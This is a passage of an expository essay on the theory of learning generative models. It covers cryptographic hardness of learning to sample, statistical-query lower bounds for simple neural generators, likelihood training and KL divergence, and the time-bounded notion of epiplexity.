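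TV(G(U), uniform distribution on L) ≤ ε,

where U is a random seed and TV is the total variation distance.

A generator that memorises its training strings does not meet the definition. If it sees 1,000 strings from a language of a million and only repeats them, its distance from the target is at least 0.999. The generator that fools the discriminators does not meet it either, because it misses almost all of the target's strings.

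If computing time doesn't matter, a number of samples that grows with the class's VC dimension is enough to learn to sample. Earlier efficient algorithms by De, Diakonikolas and Servedio required, among other things, an efficient online learner, which makes few mistakes even when an adversary chooses the examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such a learner isn't always necessary. If one-way functions exist, a modification of a class that Blum built from pseudorandom functions is computationally hard to learn online, but a polynomial-time algorithm can learn to sample. So building a class of targets from cryptography doesn't by itself make their distributions hard to learn.

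They then replace the online learner with an algorithm that finds a rule in the class consistent with a given set of labelled examples. This requires the ability to sample from, and count, the strings that satisfy several rules at once, which they show is necessary in general. If certain digital signatures are secure, there is a class that no polynomial-time algorithm learns to sample, even though it is possible to efficiently find consistent rules and to sample and count the strings that satisfy any single rule.

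Signatures are a natural source of such examples, because a sampler that produced new messages with valid signatures would be forging them. They also show that relaxing the goal to passing every feasible test doesn't always help. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, so a small circuit with the key built in could detect a generator whose signatures were invalid. If the generator instead repeated the signed messages it had seen, a circuit that stored the same list could detect that too.

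### Finding a good generator

Chen and colleagues' GAN theorem says that a bad generator can look good. Whether a learner can find a good generator from samples is a separate problem, and it can be hard even when the target comes from a tiny network. In *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, Chen, Li and Li prove this for the one-hidden-layer generators described earlier, whose output is Gaussian in every direction but one. Each of these targets is at least a constant away from the Gaussian distribution in total variation. Still, every statistical query algorithm that finds a distribution close to an arbitrary target of this kind needs at least

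d^(c·log d/log log d)

queries for some constant c > 0, which is more than any polynomial. The bound applies whatever form the algorithm's answer takes, so it isn't merely a matter of recovering the network's weights.

The proof begins with a distribution on the line that is far from Gaussian, but whose average values of x, x², x³ and so on, up to a power of order log d/log log d, almost exactly match the Gaussian's. It then places this distribution along a randomly chosen hidden direction. A query that isn't aligned with that direction gives nearly the same answer as it would for pure Gaussian noise. There are so many nearly perpendicular directions that each query rules out only a few of them.

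It is easy to produce the one-dimensional distribution with a network whose slopes are unlimited, but hard with one whose weights are moderate. Chen, Li and Li start from a network with unlimited slopes and change it gradually, following a differential equation that keeps the matching averages constant, until its weights are polynomially bounded.

A learner that outputs the Gaussian fails a small test along the hidden direction. The computational standard could therefore require a model to pass every small test that *exists*, or only those that somebody could *find* from the data. The Gaussian fails the stronger requirement, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can find, for every hidden direction, the test that the Gaussian fails. The generator in the GAN theorem meets the stronger requirement, because it passes all polynomial-size tests, including those designed with full knowledge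 of how it works. The weaker requirement may be enough in practice, until somebody learns the direction in another way.

This kind of hardness extends beyond neural networks. In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain that, under cryptographic conjectures, no efficient algorithm can learn every distribution that has an efficient sampler. They expect more restricted problems to be easier, and efficient algorithms with guarantees exist for ReLU generators without a hidden layer.

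### Likelihood and the bounded observer

The earlier equilibrium result is specific to GANs because it concerns training that stops when the discriminator can no longer improve. But the fooling generator passes bounded tests however it was trained, so the same problem arises for a diffusion model or a language model judged by human ratings, benchmark scores or a classifier meant to separate real from generated samples. The circuit barrier likewise applies to any explicit generator.

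Training by likelihood is different. The model assigns each data point x a probability Q(x), and training lowers the average of log 1/Q(x). Goldberg and colleagues describe the link to compression: an outcome with probability p has a code of roughly log₂(1/p) bits, so the loss is the average length of the data in the model's code. If P is the true distribution, the loss equals

H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A loss close to the minimum H(P) guarantees statistical closeness, since total variation is at most √(KL/2) when KL is in natural units. An excess of 0.02 means that no test has an advantage above 0.1. For an image of 12,288 numbers, however, that allows an excess of less than two millionths per number.

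A low-entropy generator has infinite loss by this measure because it gives probability zero to almost every string in the target. GAN training doesn't measure this loss because a GAN's generator only produces samples. Computing the probability that a pseudorandom generator gives a string is infeasible, since a quick test for whether that probability is zero would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings.

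A model that does provide its probabilities also provides a test of itself. Use log 1/Q(x) as the score. Its average on the model's own samples is H(Q), and its average on real data is H(P) + KL(P‖Q). If the model passes this test within ε, then

H(Q) ≥ H(P) + KL(P‖Q) − ε.

So its entropy can't fall noticeably below that of the data. For a language model, this test costs little more than running the model.

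The error can still go the other way. Finzi and colleagues define a measure that describes this case. They consider programs that can, within a time limit T, both draw samples and compute probabilities. For data X, they find the program P* that minimises

|P*| + E[log₂ 1/P*(X)],

the length of the program plus the average code length of the data. The first term is the *epiplexity* of X, and stands for the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second is its time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random.

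Their first main theorem applies this to a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to n. For polynomial-time observers, its output has a time-bounded entropy between n − 2 − nε and n + c, where ε is the largest advantage of any polynomial-time test and c is a constant. Its epiplexity is at most c + nε. The output has at most k bits of ordinary entropy, but to such an observer it is almost pure noise with nothing to learn. This is because at most one in 2^t random n-bit strings has a code at least t bits shorter than n, so a model that compressed the generator's output much better than that would distinguish it from random strings.

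Less has been proved about how much structure data can have. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some distributions have an epiplexity of at least order log n, which is tiny compared with what large models seem to extract from text. For real data, they estimate epiplexity from training curves, for example by measuring the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss.

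They also explain why fitting a likelihood can require more than generating the data did. A novelist may choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. In one experiment, they applied four steps of a simple cellular automaton to 32 random bits, hid h of those bits and trained a transformer to predict the result from the rest. The loss approached the theoretical minimum of h bits, but the computation required grew exponentially with h. The model learned a procedure for inferring the hidden bits, and the program that generated the data contains no such procedure.

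For a local PRG the whole seed is hidden. Suppose a model is trained by maximum likelihood on 200-sign strings that such a generator produces from 50-sign seeds. The best possible loss is at most 50 bits. A model that learns no pattern converges to the uniform distribution. Its loss is 200 bits, and it is as far from the data in W1 as the fooling generator is from its target. If the strings really were uniform, its loss would still be 200 bits, which would then be the best possible. Known attacks can distinguish the two cases at this size, but if local PRGs exist and the seed is long enough, no polynomial-time computation can.
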